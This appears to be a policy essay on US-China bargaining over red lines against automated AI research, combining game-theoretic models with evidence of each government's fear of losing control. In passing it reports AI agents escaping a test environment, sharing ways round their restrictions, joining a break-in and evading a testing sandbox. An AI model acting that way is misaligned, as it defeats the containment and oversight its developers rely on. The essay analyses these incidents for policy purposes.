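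Leaving aside the danger of losing control, Norland might promise Estmark 40 points once Norland has superintelligence. That is better than the 30 Estmark expects from a fight, but Norland could then take all 100, and nobody could make it keep its word. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country which alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain such an overwhelming advantage. It also argues that rivals might welcome another country's superintelligence if they could be sure of a share in the benefits.

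Poor understanding makes even an honest promise worth much less. Suppose a perfect lie detector showed that Norland meant to keep its word. If Norland had a 30 per cent risk of losing control of its AI, Estmark would want a promise of about 65 points before it preferred this arrangement to a fight. Norland would then expect to end up slightly below zero, which is worse for it than a fight. If Norland crossed the line, no division of influence would suit both governments, however honest they were, so they would have to agree that Norland should not cross it.

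*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two ways of making promises more reliable. AI might become good enough at detecting lies to test whether leaders mean what they sign, or a country might build a superintelligence that refuses to help it disempower others. The second would be the stronger guarantee, because it would still hold if the leaders changed their minds. But Norland could build such an AI only if it knew how to control what the AI would refuse to do, and it would have to convince Estmark that it had succeeded. By then, Norland would probably fear losing control much less.

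Fearon describes another remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of its new strength in advance. European powers that gained territory used to compensate their neighbours in this way. Norland could give Estmark a copy of its best model and the chips to run it. This might reassure Estmark that Norland won't dominate it, but if nobody understands the model, it would also create a second project that might escape control.

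### Recklessness as leverage

Schelling recalls a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where some money is hidden. The mate laughs, because a dead man cannot tell them where it is. Norland would be in the captain's position if it threatened to release a system that was certain to ruin both countries.

A threat that leaves something to chance is more believable. Suppose Norland lets its agents work without supervision, at a 2 per cent risk per month of losing control, and says it will stop when Estmark gives way in a border dispute. A disaster would take each country from 50 points to −100, so each loses 3 points a month on average. If Norland's leaders believe the risk is only half a per cent, they will expect to lose 0.75 points a month and can hold out for longer, so Estmark may decide to give way.

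A government can gain a bargaining advantage by caring less about the danger of losing oversight, or by seeming to. It might even benefit from not studying the risk, since leaders who have never funded a serious study can sincerely say they see no danger. This is the most worrying effect, because it gives governments a reason to neglect research that would benefit everyone.

The tactic has limits. To give the necessary assurance, Norland would have to persuade Estmark that its own AI was dangerous enough to fear and yet obedient enough to switch off. Norland would find it hard to show both if nobody understood the system. Estmark might also respond with a reckless project of its own, which would raise the chance of a disaster within a year from about 22 to 38 per cent.

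Norland could instead advance by steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling compares this to a child who, told not to go in the water, dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. A laboratory might let agents choose experiments one month and approve training runs the next. Estmark would hardly risk war over either change, but after a year of such changes humans might no longer be making any of the decisions.

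### Does ignorance favour agreement?

In one respect the danger does make agreement easier. Before the two governments took it into account, both would have preferred any settlement that gave Norland between 30 and 70 points to fighting. With a 30 per cent risk, that range widens to between 0 and 85. Fearon suggests that secrecy and bluffing may do more harm when the range of acceptable deals is narrow, so a wider range should help.

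Fearon is also optimistic about the stag hunt, the game in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. He thinks it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, because they can talk to each other. If Norland and Estmark both fear a loss of control enough to be in a stag hunt, diplomacy might achieve a lot.

But in Fearon's account, before almost every war there are deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. States fight because they cannot find one or cannot trust each other to keep it, and a wider range of deals does not help them trust each other. The effect of ignorance also depends on what the governments don't know. If neither knows whether the AI is controllable and both fear the worst, they have a reason to hold back together, but not knowing who is ahead or what the other's laboratory is doing makes them more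 likely to fight by mistake. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, because it increases the risk of miscalculation. Norland and Estmark would probably be ignorant in both ways.

### When one side trusts its controls

Suppose Norland's researchers find a better way to control AI, and the government lowers its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent. Norland would now expect 60 points from crossing the line unopposed, compared with the 50 it has. In this example, crossing unopposed becomes the better choice once the estimated risk falls below 25 per cent. Norland can therefore lose its own reason for restraint long before it has solved the problem of control.

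Estmark still has strong reason to object, because it expects to lose all its influence if Norland crosses the line and keeps control. Better control makes that outcome more likely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. American progress in AI safety would not do much to reassure a government with that fear.

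Estmark could still threaten sabotage, but that threat would then be Norland's only reason to respect the line. The remaining dispute would be over which state dominates, and its stakes would be lower if, as Fearon argues, nuclear deterrents can survive superintelligence.

Norland may also be wrong about its new method. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always work. A laboratory that poorly understands its AI will struggle to judge whether its controls are working. If the true risk were still 30 per cent, Norland would be crossing the line against its own interests.

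Estmark could try to keep Norland's support for the red line by offering it a larger share of influence. At a risk of 20 per cent, Norland would willingly hold back for anything above 60 points. Estmark would be left with almost 40, which is twice what it would expect from a fight. But Norland would demand more as its controls improved, and once the risk was below about 12 per cent, Estmark would rather fight than agree. Such offers could therefore preserve the agreement through moderate progress in AI safety, but probably not through a breakthrough.

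### Should rivals share safety methods?

If Norland gave its new method to Estmark, Estmark's scientists could test it themselves instead of relying on Norland's word. The two governments might then reach similar estimates of the risk, and either would be less likely to cause a disaster if it crossed the line. Rendall and colleagues consider joint research on AI safety essential and warn that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it.

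But sharing the method could also remove Estmark's reason for restraint. Suppose Estmark has caught up with Norland and neither expects sabotage. At a 20 per cent risk, each government expects 50 points if both hold back, 60 if it crosses alone, 20 if both cross, and −20 if only the other crosses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas at 30 per cent it would have been a trust dilemma.

A safer technology could therefore leave both countries in more danger. If the governments would have kept to the line when the risk was 30 per cent, a shared method that cuts the risk to 20 per cent but leads them to race exposes everybody to a danger they would have avoided. Sharing the method would then reduce the overall danger only if the line had more than a two-in-three chance of failing without it. A method that cut the risk to 2 per cent would be worth sharing even if that chance were only one in ten.

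Keeping the method secret would not preserve the old bargain either, because Norland would still want to cross the line. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on how safe automated research must be before anyone may begin it, who will test the methods, and how to divide the influence that follows. They could then share the methods without setting off a race, if each trusted the other to keep the agreement.

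Some safety methods are less likely than others to weaken restraint. A test that reveals when an AI is deceiving its developers may show that a project is more dangerous than its government believed, and inspectors from the other country could use the test too. By contrast, a technique that makes agents more obedient when unsupervised gives both governments more reason to stop supervising them.

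## Do the United States and China believe that advanced AI could escape control?

Every calculation about Norland and Estmark started from a percentage risk of losing control. No leader in Washington or Beijing has published such a figure, so outsiders have to use speeches, regulations, Party journals and behaviour to infer what the two governments believe.

Some of this evidence is much better than the rest. A government that halted a promising project for fear of losing control would be giving up possible gains because of that belief. Official texts, such as a leader's speech or a regulator's framework, require less sacrifice, but officials then have to work with the wording. An article in an authoritative Party journal shows what the leadership is willing to see in print, which may fall well short of policy. The opinion of one scientist or executive is evidence about a government's beliefs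 only if the government listens to that person.

Suppose an observer sees a 30 per cent chance that a government seriously fears losing control of AI. If a fearful government is three times as likely as an unworried one to publish a warning, a warning should raise the observer's estimate to 56 per cent. If a fearful government is thirty times as likely to halt a project, a halt should raise it to 93 per cent. The ratios are invented, but they show why many speeches can be weaker evidence than one cancelled training run. Nearly all the evidence from the two governments so far consists of statements.

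### The American government

The main American official text is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), it called on the government to evaluate the national security risks of leading Chinese models, enforce export controls on computing power more strictly, coordinate with allies and prepare for AI incidents. The plan also recommended research on interpreting and controlling AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. But it presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, which is a different concern from AI escaping control.

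Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the UN Security Council that "the improper use of AI systems can erode deterrence". That warning is about misuse, in which people cause harm with AI that does what they want.

Remler, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees China as the main source of danger. He accepts that any capable AI without adequate safeguards carries some risk, but thinks the most significant risks come from the political system that builds and deploys it. He criticizes Western researchers for concentrating on American laboratories and inflating the risks of technology "built under the rule of law". This is one analyst's view, though it matches the emphasis of the Action Plan. It would be a much better argument for imposing a red line on China than for agreeing on one with China.

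Donald Trump has sounded both dismissive and worried about advanced AI within a few months. In September 2026 he brushed off AI doomsaying to protect the American lead over China, according to a headline published alongside The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November he said of superintelligence, "It may be too super," as jacquesthibs reports, and spoke of guardrails agreed with Xi Jinping. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. A government could fully comply with that agreement while its laboratories handed all their research to AI agents.

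Trump may have changed his mind, or he may have been speaking to a different audience. He may also think that predictions of doom are exaggerated and still want some limits. His November remarks are better evidence than an adviser's would be, because he has the power to act on them, but they aren't binding and he could quickly reverse them.

### Warnings from American laboratories

The people building American AI are far more explicit. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on AI as an alien kind of mind. According to a Chinese account, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报：异类心智正在诞生，恐将脱离掌控* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory had really solved how to monitor such systems and keep them aligned with human intentions.

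Two days later Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The researchers did not claim that today's models pose a high and imminent threat. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, relayed the report to Chinese readers in an article that *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter.

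Hubinger's figure is just above the earlier one-in-eleven threshold, so a government that adopted it and feared extinction enough would have a selfish reason to keep its own AI research under human direction. Nothing published suggests that the White House has adopted the figure.

Some of the people issuing warnings have made sacrifices for their views. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither his employer nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. OpenAI also gave up training time when it paused that month, though the pause lasted only days and followed an embarrassing incident. But Anthropic keeps expanding the share of its research that Claude does. Its leaders may believe that the danger is real and that a careful company should stay in front. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they believe this or are not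 really alarmed, because both lead to the same behaviour.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the industry "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls the phrase "incredibly hollow". Some prominent researchers reject the fear that AI could escape control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human behaviour onto them.

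### Xi's speech and the Chinese frameworks

In official documents, the Chinese government has gone further than the American government in acknowledging this risk. In September 2024, China's cyberspace regulator oversaw a safety framework whose drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Alarmed Western researchers describe a similar scenario.

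The second version of the regulator's framework, released in September 2025, added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could occur before the AI begins to seek power. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. A third version followed in September 2026. It concentrates on AI agents and robots and treats loss of control as a core risk, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Martin adds that the framework is guidance and has no legal force.

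Chinese officials have kept the scenario through three versions and made it more prominent. This shows that they think it is worth planning for, but it does not show that they think it is likely, since governments also plan for unlikely events such as asteroid strikes.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be a trusted tool of humanity, that measures against loss of control needed timely improvement, and that people must ensure AI "always remains under human control" (translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, concludes that Xi has put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. In a one-party state, few texts are more official than a statement by the leader, and lower officials will repeat it for years.

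It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Two days after the speech, the state news agency Xinhua (新华社) explained it to the public in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) (roughly, "Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability"). The article's examples of what could go wrong were biased algorithms, information cocoons and the abuse of personal data. It also mentioned technology running out of control and harming human welfare, but not a system that escapes.

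Chinese officials often use the word for "controllable", *kekong*, in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, which describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off. A June 2026 article in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* uses the phrase this way when it calls for AI development that does not depend on foreign chips. An American negotiator who hears that China wants controllable AI should therefore ask whether this means AI that humans can control or AI that foreigners cannot cut off. Xi's longer phrase, "under human control", is harder to read as a point about supply chains.

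China has also written more practical rules. Joint guidelines issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. These measures would help as much with an ordinary faulty product as with a runaway system, so it is hard to tell from the guidelines which one the regulators had in mind.

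### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theory journal, published an article under the name Qing Yuan on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The passage that drew attention comes after a discussion of deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and describes dangers that Qing Yuan calls more alarming still. It says that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that there might even be major risks to human survival.

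Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others read it as the journal's own view and see no change in policy. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) repeated the passage word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version of the article, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

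Translators also disagree about the phrase *zhineng baofa*. "Intelligence explosion" suggests AI that improves itself faster and faster, whereas some Chinese readers understand a looser "burst" of intelligence, which could mean rapid progress by the whole industry. The warning about survival is just as grave either way, but only in the first reading does the danger come from automated AI research. A government that feared a general boom would have no particular reason to draw a red line at such research. Elsewhere in the article, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes "intelligence explosion" more plausible as a translation.

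The rest of the article is much more cautious than the famous sentence. Qing Yuan wants governments to set safety red lines and keep AI under human control, but does not say what the lines would forbid. Qing Yuan also wants industry to have room to experiment, and never suggests slowing down. The article recommends that rivals start cooperating on less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A ban on automated AI research would be among the most sensitive topics. Starting with the least sensitive ones suggests that Qing Yuan does not expect an intelligence explosion within two years.

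The Party press had carried a very different view five months earlier. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿) in June, the scholar Yang Jianlei wrote that AI is not a mysterious "digital life" and that panic about machines replacing people comes from misunderstanding the technology. He warned that this misunderstanding could lead to strategic misjudgement. *Hongqi Wengao* is *Qiushi*'s sister journal, so its editors are unlikely to have printed a view the leadership considered heretical.

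OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment between the two articles, which may have changed some minds. On 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary by 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026). Zhong Yan writes that what people had long feared has finally happened, and compares the agents to an exam candidate who runs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong Yan cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, along with Yann LeCun's scepticism, and concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

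Zhong Yan then answers the question in the title by blaming the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. This matters for a shared red line because a Chinese official could sincerely believe that AI might escape control and still see it as a result of American carelessness. In August, however, Chinese officials got some evidence about their own country's models when Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got round a testing sandbox run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

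### Chen Yixin and the charge of "fearmongering"

The best evidence that Beijing has other priorities is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which appeared on 13 September 2026 in the cyberspace regulator's magazine. The Chinese text, as excerpted in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), sets out six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and threaten the political system.
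2. AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users leak data to foreign products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and automatic decisions strain social governance and make it hard to say who is responsible.
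6. AI changes warfare, as Chen thinks the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel has shown.

Thorbecke notes that Chen's list does not mention human extinction. She infers that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Chen's fifth item comes closest to loss of control, but his concern there is liability and outdated law.

Chen's essay is strong evidence of the Ministry of State Security's views, but weaker evidence of the whole government's. The ministry's work is catching spies and protecting the Party, so its minister would put hostile forces first whatever Xi privately thought about superintelligence. The regulator released its framework naming loss of control one day after the essay appeared. Chen himself used grander language in an April article for *Qiushi*, though he was thinking of weapons. He wrote of AI's tremendous impact on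 "future warfare and human civilization", according to Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy.

Chen also describes AI as a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). He calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Security is a condition to meet in pursuing the goal, which is a leap in China's AI capabilities.

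In the same week, China rejected the alarm from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", and the *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic. Chinese officials objected largely to the motives of the people raising the alarm, which does not show that they think the danger is imaginary. Anthropic is an American company near the front of the race, and a general slowdown would preserve the American lead, so Beijing has the same reason to discount its warnings as Norland had to discount Estmark's. Chinese media also reported the Anthropic researchers' fears and published a long, rather sympathetic account of Pachocki's essay.

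Chinese scholars who talk to Americans are openly concerned about losing control of AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reports that experts from the two countries have discussed loss-of-control risks in unofficial meetings, and that many on both sides share similar concerns. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, lists loss of control among the dangers that should turn the two countries into "co-risk bearers". Xiao, however, names cyberattacks and biological misuse as the two areas that deserve particular attention. These are the views of individuals close to policy, so they show little more than that concern about loss of control is respectable in Beijing.

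### Laboratories that want self-improving models

Chinese AI companies talk about self-improvement as an ordinary engineering goal. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. Taken literally, Zhipu's goal is close to what a red line on automated research would forbid.

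One observer, Jacquesthibs, has the impression that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, that would explain their calm. An engineer who expects AI to do a colleague's work without tiring will see a model that trains itself as a way to save on salaries. That engineer would worry about who could stop it only if they expected it to become far more capable than people. Jacquesthibs adds that opinion can shift quickly.

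Anthropic and OpenAI warn about loss of control while pursuing similar plans, so the Chinese companies' plans do not prove that the companies disbelieve in the danger. But American executives discuss the danger and the ambition together, while in the Chinese statements that have reached Western readers, the ambition is much easier to find than the danger.

### Other governments

Britain funds an AI Security Institute, whose specialists test models from several countries. The institute's work on Kimi K3 suggests that the British government thinks containment might fail. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Zhong Yan thinks Europe regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation.

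Russian leaders have said little in public about AI escaping control. Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on AI, from 2017, is that whoever leads in it will rule the world. The remark does not address losing control of AI.

### Three ways to read the evidence

Official concern about advanced AI has grown in both countries. China's regulators described a runaway system in 2024, expanded the scenario in 2025 and called loss of control a core risk in 2026. Xi and *Qiushi* have also taken up the theme. Trump at first dismissed predictions of doom but later said superintelligence might be "too super". However, the two governments have converged mostly on the phrase "human control", which can mean that a soldier approves a strike, that a customer can overrule a shopping agent, or that humanity can still switch off its machines. Only the third meaning gives a government reason to fear its own laboratories.

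Thorbecke's alternative, that Beijing worries more about disorder than about rogue AI, fits Chen's essay and Xinhua's choice of examples. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) similarly ties China's AI race to the need to preserve the Party's control. Remler goes further and regards the Chinese safety framework as an instrument of political control. He notes that the 2025 version lists challenges to the existing social order among the safety risks.

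This reading is probably right about the order of Beijing's fears, but the order doesn't show how strong each fear is. A government can rank runaway AI below deepfakes and still be willing to forbid it, especially if the ban would require it to give up little. The Party's preoccupation with control could even make it more willing to accept a ban. Remler describes an organisation that tolerates no independent centres of power, and an AI that ignored its instructions would be one. The same preoccupation could also make officials overconfident, since they have spent decades trying to control new technologies and have mostly succeeded, even with the internet, which was supposed to be uncontrollable.

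Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence is largely an American construction. Much of Chinese policy supports his view. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. Yang's article praises China's factories and power grid as places to put AI to work. If Beijing is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States may have no rival in the race that American officials cite as the reason to cross the red line.

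But "AI Plus" also promotes automated research and development, and by late 2026 at least one leading Chinese company wanted a model that trains itself. A state can gradually automate AI research without deciding to race for superintelligence, because each step makes its models cheaper and better. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore more convincing about what the Chinese government intends than about what Chinese laboratories will do.

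Zhipu's next model could provide better evidence of China's beliefs than another article in *Qiushi*. China already requires public AI services to pass a government security review before launch. If regulators held back a self-trained model because its makers could not explain how it had been built, they would be giving up something valuable for fear of losing control. If they approved it after checking mainly that it gave government-approved answers about Taiwan, Thorbecke's reading would be much stronger.

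## What happens to a shared line when rivals disagree about control?

A state that does not fear losing control of its AI has no selfish reason to keep its own laboratories behind a red line, so its rival has to persuade, pay or threaten it.

### Four combinations of belief

| What the two governments believe | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Both fear losing control | A shared line, if each knows that the other is afraid |
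| Only one fears it | An imposed line, or none |
| Neither fears it | No shared line, but perhaps two imposed ones |
| Each trusts its own controls but not its rival's | Two imposed lines, or a shared one if each has enough doubt about its own controls |

Even if neither government fears losing control of AI, each may fear being dominated by the other, and the threat of sabotage may restrain both. To an outsider, this restraint might look like a shared line.

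Governments that trust only their own engineers can end up racing out of fear. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "saviour's trap". Suppose that building the first powerful AI is worth 1, coming second is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −10 to both countries. A government that puts its own risk of disaster at 10 per cent and its rival's at 30 expects −0.1 if it builds first and −3 if its rival does. It would therefore much rather be first, even though it expects a net loss from building. If a disaster were worth −20 instead, the gap between first and second place would grow from 2.9 to 4.9, so a government that feared disaster more would have a stronger reason to race.

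But Tan assumes that the race is already under way, and so compares only first place with second. If nobody builds, both governments in this example get 0, which is better than −0.1, so they could still share a line if each trusted the other to stop. If each instead puts its own risk at 5 per cent, building alone is worth 0.45, and each government wants a line that binds only its rival.

### Equal rivals with unequal fears

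Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, but the formulas in their race model can still handle the case. Suppose that Norland and Estmark are now equally advanced and that the model's starting values apply (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2 and *s* = 0.85), so a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. Norland sets the cost of lost control, *C*, at 3, and Estmark sets it at 0.5. The results are a calculation, not a forecast:

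| What each state expects | Norland (*C* = 3) | Estmark (*C* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races alone | 0.272 | 0.526 |
| Both race | −0.025 | 0.350 |
| It pauses alone | 0.015 | 0.270 |

Norland does better by pausing and Estmark does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. So Norland pauses, Estmark races, and they have no shared line.

Norland's fear also keeps it from making a believable threat to race in return. If Estmark believed that threat, it would expect 0.350 from racing and 0.500 from a joint pause, so it would hold back. But Estmark knows that Norland would do worse by racing in return than by pausing alone. If Norland were slightly less afraid, with a *C* of 2, it could make the threat believable, because it would expect 0.125 from racing in return and 0.117 from pausing alone.

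Norland still has three options. One is to persuade Estmark, which does not have to fully share Norland's view. Estmark will hold back once its *C* passes about 0.76, and it does not need to trust Norland, because Norland will pause anyway.

Norland should be able to persuade Estmark not to cross the line with a payment worth about 3 per cent of a safe victory, because Estmark gains only 0.026 by crossing, while Norland loses 0.485. It is harder to say what form the payment should take. Advanced chips would help Estmark cheat, and regular payments would give every government a reason to seem unconcerned about AI.

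The last option is force. Estmark would stop racing if it thought sabotage had more than about a 5 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. Norland might well carry out its threat of sabotage, because it expects so little from letting Estmark race.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, recommends an approach between force and inducement. He argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a deal would spare China both the throttling and a lasting American lead.

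The calculation probably makes Estmark too easy to win over, because in it the two states disagree about how bad a loss of control would be. Real governments are more likely to disagree about how probable it is. Suppose Estmark accepts Norland's *C* of 3 but thinks its own engineers would lose control only 2 per cent of the time, and expects the same gain in speed from racing. It then gains 0.125 by racing alone, nearly five times as much as before, and would hold back only if its *C* were above about 12. Norland could not change Estmark's policy by arguing that runaway AI would be terrible, because Estmark already agrees.

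### When a sincere warning looks like a trick

Even two governments that fear the same thing can fail to share a red line, because each has to guess what the other believes. Suppose both set *C* at 1, so that each needs to be about 70 per cent confident in the other before it will pause. If each sees an even chance that its rival is a sceptic who will race regardless, neither can be that confident. Both then race and expect a payoff of 0.275. If each had known what the other believed, both would have paused and expected 0.500.

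Each could simply say that it was afraid, but so could a government that only wanted to slow its rival down.

The reaction to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 shows how badly a disagreement about control can damage a shared line. The essay in which he made the call also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ...", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Anthropic had also argued, in a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI. Amodei may sincerely fear both runaway AI and a Chinese lead, but a Chinese official reading the essay would have found a warning about a common danger next to a request that would hurt only China.

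Chinese commentators were understandably suspicious of the proposed slowdown. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) compares it to the Hongmen banquet, a famous feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. In this view, China could join and submit to standards based on American practice, or refuse and be blamed for endangering the world. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argues that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act accordingly. It points out that Amodei published his essay a day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. As a state newspaper, Global Times has its own reasons to make this argument, but it is fair to judge a company's stated beliefs by its behaviour.

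Some listeners interpret opposite messages in the same way, so they cannot learn anything from either. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. This suspicion has some basis in recent history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned, in 2021 and 2022, into concern about China in particular, and then into the export controls of October 2022.

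In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) wants to make China "properly scared". He may be right about the goal, but announcing it in public is awkward because it is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who already suspect that Americans are trying to frighten them.

A sceptic can also pretend to be afraid. If Estmark, with its *C* of 0.5, can persuade a rival with a *C* of 1 to pause, it expects 0.526 from racing alone, compared with 0.350 from an open race. It gains nothing by pretending to the more frightened Norland, which would pause anyway. Sceptics therefore gain most by deceiving moderately worried governments, whose restraint depends on trust. Those governments have good reason to be wary of a rival that starts warning about the dangers of AI just after falling behind.

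### What could convince a sceptic?

#### Joint evaluations

A test can be more convincing than a warning if the sceptical state runs it on its own models. Norland and Estmark could agree to test, for example, whether an agent stops working when told to, even if stopping lowers its score. Each could run the test at home without showing the other its models. If Estmark's own agents kept working, its officials could not easily dismiss the result as a Norlandic trick.

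The two sides would first have to agree on what they were looking for. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) reports that the closest Chinese equivalent to a test for dangerous capabilities treated hazardous chemicals as a matter of "content security". It tested whether a model produced harmful text, not whether the model made a weapon easier to build. A Chinese and an American laboratory could therefore both report that a model had passed and mean different things. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) sensibly suggests that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

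A joint evaluation can show that today's agents disobey in certain conditions, but not that a far more capable successor would escape. An official who regards disobedience as an ordinary defect will expect engineers to fix it. It would help if each government wrote down beforehand which results would change its mind. The side that fears escape would have to do this too, because the models might pass the evaluation.

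#### Disclosure of incidents

An admission that embarrasses the speaker is easier to believe than a warning that benefits them, but the listener may still draw a different lesson from it. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, recounts how OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on a defunct German software wiki, where they shared ways to get round their restrictions. Nearly 700 of the company's agents later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Neither incident involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer, so a sceptic in Beijing could conclude that OpenAI was careless. Beijing would find it harder to explain the case of Kimi K3 this way, because a Chinese model got round a British testing sandbox.

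*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, has said the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. A private channel would make it easier to admit failures. But each admission would also be less damaging to the country making it, and so less convincing unless it came with details the other side could check, such as logs or a way to reproduce the behaviour.

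Tan doubts that even serious accidents would slow a race, because the winner would still take everything. That follows if the rival is certain to race anyway. But an accident could still matter to governments that can wait together, if it changes what they think of their own controls.

Rivals may also need to disclose what their models can do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. As in the simpler models, greater danger favours restraint. But if each firm can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States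 and China. A state that doubted the danger but feigned concern would agree to restraint in order to gain that larger lead before its rival responded.

#### Talks between scientists

Chinese officials may listen to a Chinese scientist who has checked an American argument and found it sound, even if they would ignore the American. American and Chinese researchers already have the contacts for this. They collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

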